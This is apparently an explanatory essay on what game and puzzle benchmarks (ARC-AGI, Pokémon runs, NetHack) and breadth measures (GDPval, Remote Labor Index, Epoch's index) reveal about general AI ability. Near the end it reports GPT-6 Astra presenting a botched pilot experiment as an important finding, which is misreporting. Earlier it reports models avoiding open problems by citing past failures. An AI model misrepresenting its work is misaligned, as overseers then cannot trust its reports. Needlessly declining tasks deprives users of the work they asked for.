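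Memory was another obstacle. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had filled 31 files with notes, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its mistakes. Better models took better notes, so the problem was partly in the models, not just in their software.

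False beliefs could be even more damaging than forgetting. In one of the blogger's early runs, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the blogger abandoned the run. In later instructions, the blogger tells models to treat their notes as guesses and retest them.

NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that a single mistake can end, was harder still for early models. It is part of BALROG, one of the game benchmarks in Epoch AI's correlations. In BALROG's first results, from late 2024, the best model made only about 1.5% progress through NetHack. Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem, since models died from eating rotten food even though they could say, when asked, that it was dangerous. This shows that a model can know a fact and fail to act on it, but the scores are weak evidence about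 current models because the models tested are now two years old.

### Pokémon without a walkthrough

Finishing *FireRed* doesn't show how well a model copes with a game it hasn't read about. In the blogger's run, Fable 5 wrote down an errand 141 turns before the game mentioned it, even though the instructions told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. The blogger then gave Fable 5 the same harness and the same 2,000 turns in a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026. *The Brave Wanderer* compares the two runs:

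| | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play | about 2.5 to 3 | about 0.7 to 1 |
| Uses of "blocked" in the model's writing | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Fable 5 learned the menus, caught Pokémon and won a rematch after writing a plan for it, but it was very bad at navigating. It walked past a Pokémon Center at turn 456, received a quest at turn 1,570 to go there, and was still guessing where the building was at turn 1,968.

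The comparison used only one run per game, and the fan-made game starts in a much harder maze, as the blogger acknowledges. The threefold difference in progress therefore doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge.

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, September 2026), a larger study, also found that models struggle with unfamiliar games. It used two fan-made Pokémon games that models knew little about. Models answered questions about *Pokémon Red* almost perfectly but correctly answered fewer than 30% of questions about how to progress through the fan-made games. A system with its own memory and planning failed to get its first Pokémon in either game.

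Fable 5 got further than that in a different unfamiliar game with a much simpler harness, so this can't be a limit on all current models. Ashok and colleagues also tested models on 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, but the commercial models they used were small, such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude-4.5-Haiku. The best of them, Gemini-3.6-Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. The models handled menus fairly well but often failed to walk to an object and use it, mostly because they misjudged positions on the screen or pressed a button at the wrong time.

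### When a failure matters elsewhere

ARC Prize predicts that AI agents working with unfamiliar websites and office tools will often fail "exactly like" the models in its replays. It didn't test any such work in that analysis, and the prediction is more plausible for some causes of failure than for others.

Losing its earlier reasoning hurt Sol's performance, but this is unlikely to matter much in ordinary use because ChatGPT and Codex keep the reasoning. OpenAI says it traced an earlier, surprisingly low score on another public benchmark to a harness that also dropped the reasoning. Misjudging positions on a map should matter more for a robot than for an agent filling in forms, since even the small models were relatively good with menus.

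Failure to stay coherent over thousands of steps is more worrying. Karten and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which programmers use for real work. These tools were impressive at first but struggled to stay coherent through a long Pokémon run. They might well have the same trouble in a very long programming job, though the experiment didn't test that.

There is better evidence that models give up on practical work because of beliefs they haven't tested. Mathematicians told Scientific American that models try to avoid working on open problems by citing people's failed attempts. This resembles the small model's conclusion that it couldn't move in any direction. The prompt that led Sol to the cycle double cover proof included an instruction not to dismiss the problem merely because it was unsolved, so even a model capable of finding the proof may have needed that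 warning.

We can learn about general ability from one failure when we know its cause and find the same cause in other kinds of work. The 7.8% score doesn't meet this standard very well, because much of it came from a memory problem that the model's ordinary users don't have. Fable 5's poor sense of direction is a better candidate, since it lost track of a building it had seen even though its notes survived. The blogger plans to test this with a version of *FireRed* that looks the same but has a rearranged map. If Fable 5 gets lost there too, the maze in the fan-made game can't be the whole explanation, and a useful next test would be whether the model also loses its way in a large, unfamiliar code base.

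## What success at such a game shows

We can learn something from a system's failure at a game when the cause would also hurt its performance in other kinds of work. We also need to check what a success depends on, because a system may succeed without any ability that would help it elsewhere. Some systems that have done well on ARC Prize's tests can do almost nothing else.

### Small networks that only solve puzzles

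The first two ARC benchmarks consist of static puzzles rather than games. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that it should not be possible to prepare for any of them.

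The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award, has only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while the largest language models have around a trillion. It starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and a block of numbers that serves as working notes. It revises the notes several times, uses them to rewrite the draft, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times, so it has many chances to correct mistakes. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

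This network can't read or write a sentence. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who designed it, trained other copies on very hard Sudoku puzzles and on mazes, and they solved about 87% of the Sudoku puzzles and 85% of the mazes. Each copy handles only the kind of puzzle it trained on, so the training method is fairly general but the finished network is not.

CompressARC, another of the 2025 prizewinners, is even narrower. It has 76,000 parameters and starts from random numbers for every puzzle, training only on that puzzle, so each finished network applies to only one puzzle. It looks for the shortest description of the grids, on the theory that a short description has to exploit whatever rule they follow. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card, and it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

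Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned from ARC puzzles alone in an hour and a half. It trains on all the puzzles, including the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles but not their answers. A separate learned label for each puzzle lets the network share ideas between puzzles while keeping their rules apart. The likely reason this works, according to Vakde, is that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Each rule is new but combines ideas from a limited stock, and a small network can learn a good part of it.

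Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system evolves short programs that reproduce a puzzle's grids, guided by pattern-matchers for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. A separate version rediscovered known differential equations from noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business, so the underlying idea is useful outside ARC, though the puzzle solver itself may not be.

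The 2026 contest results weaken the argument that the puzzles left unsolved at these low scores are the ones that need general ability. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, while the previous year's winner, with 4 billion parameters, scored 24% on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. Estimates of the average person's score range from 53% to 66%. All the winning systems can run offline, without help from a leading commercial model. If a system built for a contest can beat the average person by this much, it is hard to argue that the puzzles require anything like a person's general ability.

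Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, and a small network that starts from random numbers and trains on about a thousand puzzles has very little of either. By this measure, such a network could be more intelligent over the narrow range of ARC puzzles than a giant language model with the same score. The small networks lack breadth, but a test made up of one kind of puzzle can't detect that.

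### Searching a game without understanding it

In the 2025 trial, the games in ARC-AGI-3 were no harder to beat this way, although they were supposed to be. The winner, a small network called StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% even though nothing in it represented a goal. ARC Prize describes how it clicked nearly 350 times in the game vc33 without result before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

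Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, made substantial progress with a program that doesn't learn. It divides each screen into blocks of a single colour, ignores anything that looks like a status bar, and ranks the blocks by how much they resemble buttons. It also keeps a map of the screens it has reached and the moves that connect them. On each turn it tries a promising move it hasn't tried on that screen. If there is none, it takes the shortest known route to a screen where one remains.

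In eight-hour runs of up to 96,000 moves per game, this program finished a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the trial's six games. Rudakov and colleagues also compared it with other systems at 4,000 moves per game. On the three hidden games, the program finished 10 levels, random play finished 6, and a system in which GPT-4.1 wrote code to play the games finished 5. The GPT-4.1 system did no better than random play, but its result comes from a single run, so it was not clearly worse either.

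Ranking general intelligence only by the number of levels finished would have put a mapping program far above a language model. ARC Prize prevents this by counting moves. In the official contest, the mapping program finished 12 levels but used 278,158 moves, and its efficiency score was 3.64%, though a bug also held the program back.

Under the current scoring rule, StochasticGoose's average of about 14,000 moves per level would score about 0.001% on a level that people finish in 50, and ARC Prize would stop the run after 250 moves anyway. The method's score did fall sharply under this stricter rule. The mapping program works only in games where the same move always has the same effect and nothing is hidden. It was struggling by the third level of ls20 because there were too many possible screens.

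Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, entered the 2026 contest with a completely different system. ARC Prize describes The Duck, the version that won an interim prize in June. It ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open general-purpose language model, and let it write and run Python code to study the game. The model could view the board as a picture, as text or one region at a time. When the conversation grew too long, the system dropped the oldest messages. Tufa Labs went on to win the contest, scoring 72.56% on fully private games.

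Some parts of The Duck were built for these games, such as the code that turns a board into Python variables and the tool that separates its regions, but the strategy was not. Tufa Labs attributes its gains to better base models and pictures rather than to hand-made tools. The second- and third-placed entries in June also relied on a general-purpose model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the third-placed developer scored best with the entry's extra components switched off.

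Within a year, the winning approach went from a small specialised network to a general language model with a fairly light harness. This suggests that ARC-AGI-3 rewards general ability more than its trial version did, and probably more than the still puzzles do. But a high score doesn't require the general ability of the best models. A model of about 27 billion parameters was enough to put Tufa Labs in first place by June, and a model of that size is well behind the best ones at most kinds of work.

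### How ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fell

ARC-AGI-1 lasted much longer than its successors. The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Simply making language models larger hardly helped after that. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score had reached only about 34% by early 2024, although developers had scaled up their models by a factor of more than 10,000 since the contest.

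Test-time training and reasoning models did raise scores. The leading teams in the 2024 contest used test-time training, in which a model is briefly retrained on a puzzle's own examples before answering. The best open-source entry scored 53.5%, and the highest score overall was 55.5%. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. Vahdati and colleagues put the cost at $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle, although much of the saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

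ARC-AGI-2 kept the same format but required several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes on one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. It held out for less than a year:

| Benchmark | Released | First scores of about 85% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3, 87.5%, December 2024 | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%, by February 2026 | 11 months |
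| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, September 2026 | under 6 months |

ARC Prize thinks practice explains part of this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to prepare a model for puzzles it has never seen. A developer has the model invent new puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the answers with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, the model will have practised something close to almost everything in a private test set. Keeping the test puzzles secret protects against memorised answers but does little against this kind of practice.

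There is suggestive evidence that this happened. In ARC's data files, numbers stand for colours. ARC Prize did not mention ARC or the colours in its instructions to Gemini 3, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours for those numbers. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

That isn't surprising, since the public puzzles had been online for six years, along with a lot of code for displaying them. Recognising the format doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of imitation puzzles, or that the model's score depended on them. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether any overfitting was deliberate or measure how much it helped. o3 fairly clearly had some preparation, since *PotARCin* notes that it reportedly trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles.

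Developers also improved scores with software designed for the puzzles. The AI company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% by having it write, test and repair a program for each puzzle, at nearly 40 times the cost. When an observer objected that this might not transfer to real applications, Poetiq agreed that the ARC solver was specialised but said the broader system behind it was meant for general use, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

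Success on ARC Prize's puzzles often didn't carry over to its next test, though we would expect it to if solving the puzzles showed a general ability to learn new things. On ARC Prize's results page, Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scores 61.8% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about the same as an average person, but only 0.17% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Poor memory between moves may explain some of that gap, but a person with the same puzzle score would almost certainly make some progress in the games.

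### Do the solvers have the rule?

A model can produce the right grid without working out the rule. Beger and colleagues found models relying on the order of the colour numbers to solve puzzles from ConceptARC, a set that builds many puzzles around each of its simple ideas, such as "inside and outside". A model that relies on such an accidental pattern gets full credit for that puzzle but would fail another built on the same idea if the pattern were missing.

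The five further tests in *PotARCin*, from some of the same researchers, check this more thoroughly. To define a rule, for example, the model has to write a program that carries it out, which the researchers run on hundreds of grids. They also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, which no model could have seen. These are the percentages of puzzles that each model solved in the ordinary way, and of those on which it passed all five tests:

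| Model | ARC-AGI-1, solved | ARC-AGI-1, all five tests | P-ARC, solved | P-ARC, all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

MiniMax solved more of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles than Kimi but passed all five tests on about half as many. The ordinary score therefore ranks the two in the wrong order as a measure of how well they grasped the rules.

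Practice on ARC-AGI-1 would explain the models' large drop on the new puzzles, but the new puzzles may simply be harder. The researchers informally judged their difficulty to be between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and they kept any puzzle that at least one colleague could solve. They also ran most of the models with little time to reason.

*PotARCin* emphasises that models contradict themselves. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. A low figure is to be expected, because a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct program. A more useful measure is how often a model that can write the correct program still fails another test. GPT-5.4 did so in 113 of 639 attempts to make up a new example (18%). Each test took place in a separate conversation, so the model had to work out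 the rule again each time and sometimes came up with a different one.

Repeating the tests showed the same instability. The researchers ran the tests ten more times, with new examples, on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed all five. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles. People make slips too, but one correct grid is weak evidence that a model has a rule it can reuse.

A game is a better test in this respect. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to use the same rules from many positions and in new combinations, so a rule that works only by accident will usually fail at some point. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 won a level by misreading a click as teleportation, then got stuck on the next.

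### When a general system passes

Success can still be evidence of general ability. A calculator can multiply without understanding anything, but a teacher can still learn something about a child from how the child multiplies. Narrow systems show that a good score doesn't require general ability, but a broader system may have used general ability to get the same score.

ARC Prize's best example is o3, a reasoning model. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that ARC-AGI-1 identified reasoning models as something new, after years of little progress from larger models without reasoning. Models without reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026. Reasoning models later made AI programming tools far more useful, so the jump in the score did reflect an advance that mattered outside the benchmark.

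The paper goes too far in calling ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark of the time to identify this change precisely. In September 2024 OpenAI had reported that its first reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Test-time training also took contest entries above 50% on ARC-AGI-1 that year, but no comparable change followed. The o3 score was important because a general-purpose model had achieved it, and a reader of the leaderboard would already have had to know that to see the score's importance.

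GPT-6 Astra is a stronger case, because ARC Prize looked at how it played. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. One plan in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded where the controls were, which way the player was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it run code. In tu93, the maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It added rules for combat when it met guards, then a model of how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This resembles what a good engineer would do with an unfamiliar machine, and is very different from StochasticGoose's search for things to click.

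Tu93 is a public game, so Astra might have seen it in training. That can't explain its near-perfect score on the withheld games, which have mostly different mechanics. Its efficiency is also hard to explain as brute force within the game, since with the provider adapter it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected efficiency to separate people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

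The more serious doubt is whether a model passed because it had practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warned at launch that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games. ARC Prize tries to leave specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Such practice would make a pass considerably weaker evidence of a general ability to learn new things. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model is as likely to have this ability as not, and models that have it pass 95% of the time. If only 5% of models without it pass, a pass raises the chance that the model has the ability to 95%. If practice on imitations lets half of them pass, the chance is only 66%. The second case may be closer to the truth for a benchmark that has been famous for months.

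Even then, it matters what the model learned from practice. Learning to write down guesses, test them and discard the ones that fail would help with almost any unfamiliar problem, while learning to recognise a few dozen kinds of puzzle game would help little elsewhere. Astra's notes look more like guess-testing than recognition. One could check by giving Astra an equally new task that looks nothing like a grid game, such as working out how to use an undocumented piece of laboratory equipment, and comparing its performance with that of an earlier model that is equally good at familiar work.

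### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving goal

According to Faisal, ARC Prize is working on a replacement, ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks are meant to require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. ARC Prize calls this the invention gap.

ARC Prize has a reasonable defence against the old complaint that whenever a machine passes a test, some sceptic declares that the test never measured intelligence. The foundation had announced its policy in advance. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) was already using much the same definition of AGI as Kamradt's, that no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported in March, months before Astra, that the foundation planned yearly versions up to a fifth. The foundation also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that beating the benchmark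 would not prove AGI.

Replacing a test that models have beaten is also good measurement practice. GPT-6.2 scores 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three existing versions, so these versions can no longer show whether the next model is better.

A large gap between people and AI on a new version of ARC doesn't support ARC Prize's claim that AI lacks general intelligence. The designers look for tasks that people can do and AI can't, so if they find some, the first results will show a large gap however capable AI is in general. One could also collect a great many tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, but nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence. Nor could anyone ever confirm that no tasks of the kind ARC Prize looks for remain, because failing to find one might just mean that the designers hadn't looked hard enough.

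A test of invention may also break the series' rule that ordinary people set the standard. Ordinary people can work out a maze game in a few minutes, but most of them rarely come up with an original idea, at least on demand. They can still set the standard if ARC-AGI-4 requires only small inventions, such as finding an unexpected use for an object. But if it requires originality that changes a field, most people will fail it, and by the argument used against AI systems, they would lack general intelligence too.

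It is also unclear whether leading systems lack invention in the grander sense. ARC Prize's end-of-year results, as Faisal describes them, mention the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The foundation treats this as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through formally stated open problems. Choosing which problem to work on is indeed a separate part of invention. But mathematicians had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years and failed to prove it, so it seems odd to say that a proof needed no new ideas.

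ARC Prize could make its claim about the remaining gap between people and AI much easier to test by publishing how many task ideas it dropped because AI could already handle them. For ARC-AGI-3, it reported how many candidate games it tried on people, but not this number. Suppose its designers came up with 500 tasks that ordinary people can do, before checking any of them against AI. If the best systems failed 400, the gap would be wide. If they failed 5, the gap would be nearly closed, even though those 5 could still make up a benchmark on which every AI scored zero.

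## Measuring breadth of tasks instead

If designers choose tasks because AI fails them, the results can't show how much AI can do. Critics of the games would rather count the kinds of task a system does well. Researchers have built several measures of this, but the same model can get very different scores on them. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% on a battery modelled on human intelligence tests. It matched or beat professionals in 38.8% of comparisons on office work, and finished 1.7% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard.

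### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

The battery comes from *A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. To decide what a well-educated adult's versatility consists of, Hendrycks and his co-authors turned to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test scores. The theory puts a general factor at the top and a number of broad abilities beneath it. The paper gives ten such abilities ten points each:

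| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tests are easy for people, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete or recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. The paper describes kinds of task and gives examples but doesn't fix a set of questions, so graders can use the newest tests available and a developer can't simply train on the answers. However, two graders may arrive at different totals.

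The part of the battery closest to ARC-AGI-3 is worth one point out of 100. It tests working out unstated rules from feedback, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a person sorts cards by a hidden rule and is told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got no credit for this part, but a system could fail it and still score 99% overall. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that breadth in this definition means covering many domains, and that the definition does not require a system to cope with new conditions.

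The ten points for long-term memory depend more on learning, and both models scored zero on them because they kept almost nothing from one session to the next. The paper describes long context windows and search tools as workarounds that hide this weakness. By that standard, the automatic summaries that helped GPT-6 Astra finish the ARC-AGI-3 games would probably also be a workaround, so the question of what belongs to the model and what to its harness comes up here as well.

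The web page for *A Definition of AGI* still lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official score to compare with Astra's 99.9%.

### One scale for 59 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a less theoretical approach and combines whatever benchmarks people already run. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

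Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, for example, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit the scores it has collected.

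The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. No score marks the ability of a person, so the index can show that models are improving but not that one has reached AGI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as the tradeoff for combining so many benchmarks.

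A single number also hides differences that matter to users. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall when it came out and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar split in older models. Claude scored higher than predicted on programming, and Google's Gemini scored higher than predicted on a benchmark that involves images.

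The index depends on which benchmarks exist. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, including at least eight sets of mathematics problems and apparently nothing that tests hearing. *A Definition of AGI* gives hearing a tenth of its total score. Epoch AI's list also includes the first two ARC benchmarks, though not ARC-AGI-3, and two measures of professional work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. If the index agrees with any of these four, that is partly because it contains them.

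### Doing paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public, from their own work. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

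Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including animation, architectural drawings, audio editing and small video games. The average project took a freelancer about 29 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

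In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic used all 240 projects, Fable completed about 99 of them. The improvement over 13 months is far too large to be noise, because with 240 projects, chance would move the score by only about six points either way.

Astra got almost everything right on ARC-AGI-3 with its better harness, but failed nearly four-fifths of these freelance projects. Fable 5.2, which scored slightly below the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on the games, did about twice as well as the original Astra on the projects. ARC-AGI-3's developers never said that a model that beat the benchmark could edit a film, so these results don't refute them. But anyone who took 99.9% to mean that a model could do what people can do was badly wrong.

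GPT-5's scores of 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index are harder to reconcile, since both compare a model's work with a professional's. The tasks differ in two ways that probably explain most of the gap. GDPval tasks are shorter, taking an expert about seven hours on average, and most produce a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which models have had a lot of practice producing. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects more often produce a 3D model or an edited video, and one broken file can ruin the whole project.

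Neither benchmark covers much of what makes a job hard. GDPval provides exact instructions and the necessary files, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require back-and-forth with a client. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to cover more of this difficulty by giving models Epoch AI's own work, such as planning experiments and designing charts, and grading them as Epoch would grade its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the items on the marking scheme.

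Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. The newer models didn't pass either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

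Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it was reasonable, but dropping tasks that AI can do leaves the ones it still fails, much as in a new version of ARC-AGI. The results therefore show that these remaining jobs are not yet automated, but they don't show what share of Epoch's work is automated.

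### Adding up the scores

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, is 81%, which sounds like a good all-round performance. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Since one of them is zero, the answer is 0%. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result, is harsher still on low scores:

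| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in nine domains, 0% in one | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% in nine domains, 10% in one | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| 60% in all ten | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The second and third systems swap ranks depending on which mean is used, although nothing about the systems changes. The choice of mean reflects a view about whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

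Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that strength in one ability mostly can't make up for weakness in another, because a mind, like a machine, is held back by its weakest essential part. Fourati recalculated the scores from *A Definition of AGI* using a range of means, from arithmetic to harmonic, and averaged the results. GPT-5's score fell from 58% (one point higher than the total in *A Definition of AGI*) to 24%, and GPT-4's fell from 27% to 7%.

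These numbers can depend heavily on how the calculation treats a score of zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces the zero with one millionth. Replacing it with one thousandth would give about 31%, and one billionth about 8%. Nobody can measure a model's memory to one part in a million, so the choice of replacement value is purely technical.

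Small improvements can also raise the geometric mean disproportionately. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a score of 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while its true geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 55%. A system that can remember something may really be that much more general than one that can remember nothing, but a formula seems like the wrong way to establish that.

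Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over cognitive abilities are not on the same scale, and two or three such matches could easily be luck.

A more basic problem with the geometric mean is that a deaf mathematician would score zero overall because they would score zero for hearing. The arithmetic mean would allow up to 90%, still short of the 100% that *A Definition of AGI* requires. A sensible rule would have to specify which abilities a general intelligence needs, and hearing surely isn't one of them. Long-term memory is a stronger candidate. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for this reason, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent, however fast it is.

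*A Definition of AGI* concedes most of this. It warns that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

The weights are just as open to dispute. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out physical skills, while *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which starts from the same psychological theory, gives them half of its score for generality. A system that passed every mental test, including those of sight and hearing, but couldn't move or feel anything would score 100% on the first and could score as little as 50% on the second. Economic benchmarks differ over which industries to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing work by its share of GDP. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and favours fields such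 as chip design and cybersecurity, where they expect the best models to matter most. Both choices are reasonable, but they measure different things, and neither is a neutral measure of breadth.

The pass mark involves a similar choice about whether to credit unfinished work. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project that is 90% finished, while Epoch's marking scheme does. A model could therefore score 65% on one and close to zero on the other for the same work.

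### Capability and evenness

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid some of these problems by reporting one number for how capable a system is and another for how evenly it succeeds (*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, 2021).

Suppose two systems attempt 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. System A does every task up to level five and none above it. System B does five of the ten tasks at every level. Both complete 50, so they have the same capability, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would call A more general. They define generality by how sharply a system goes from success to failure as tasks get harder, so a weak system can be very general and a strong one can be a specialist. They found both combinations when they measured capability and generality in people, other animals and AI systems.

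Breadth of tasks seems closer to what people mean by "general" than any single average. It also fits the puzzling case of GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved a famous conjecture in the same month that it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. On a human scale of difficulty, these results make Sol highly capable but not very general.

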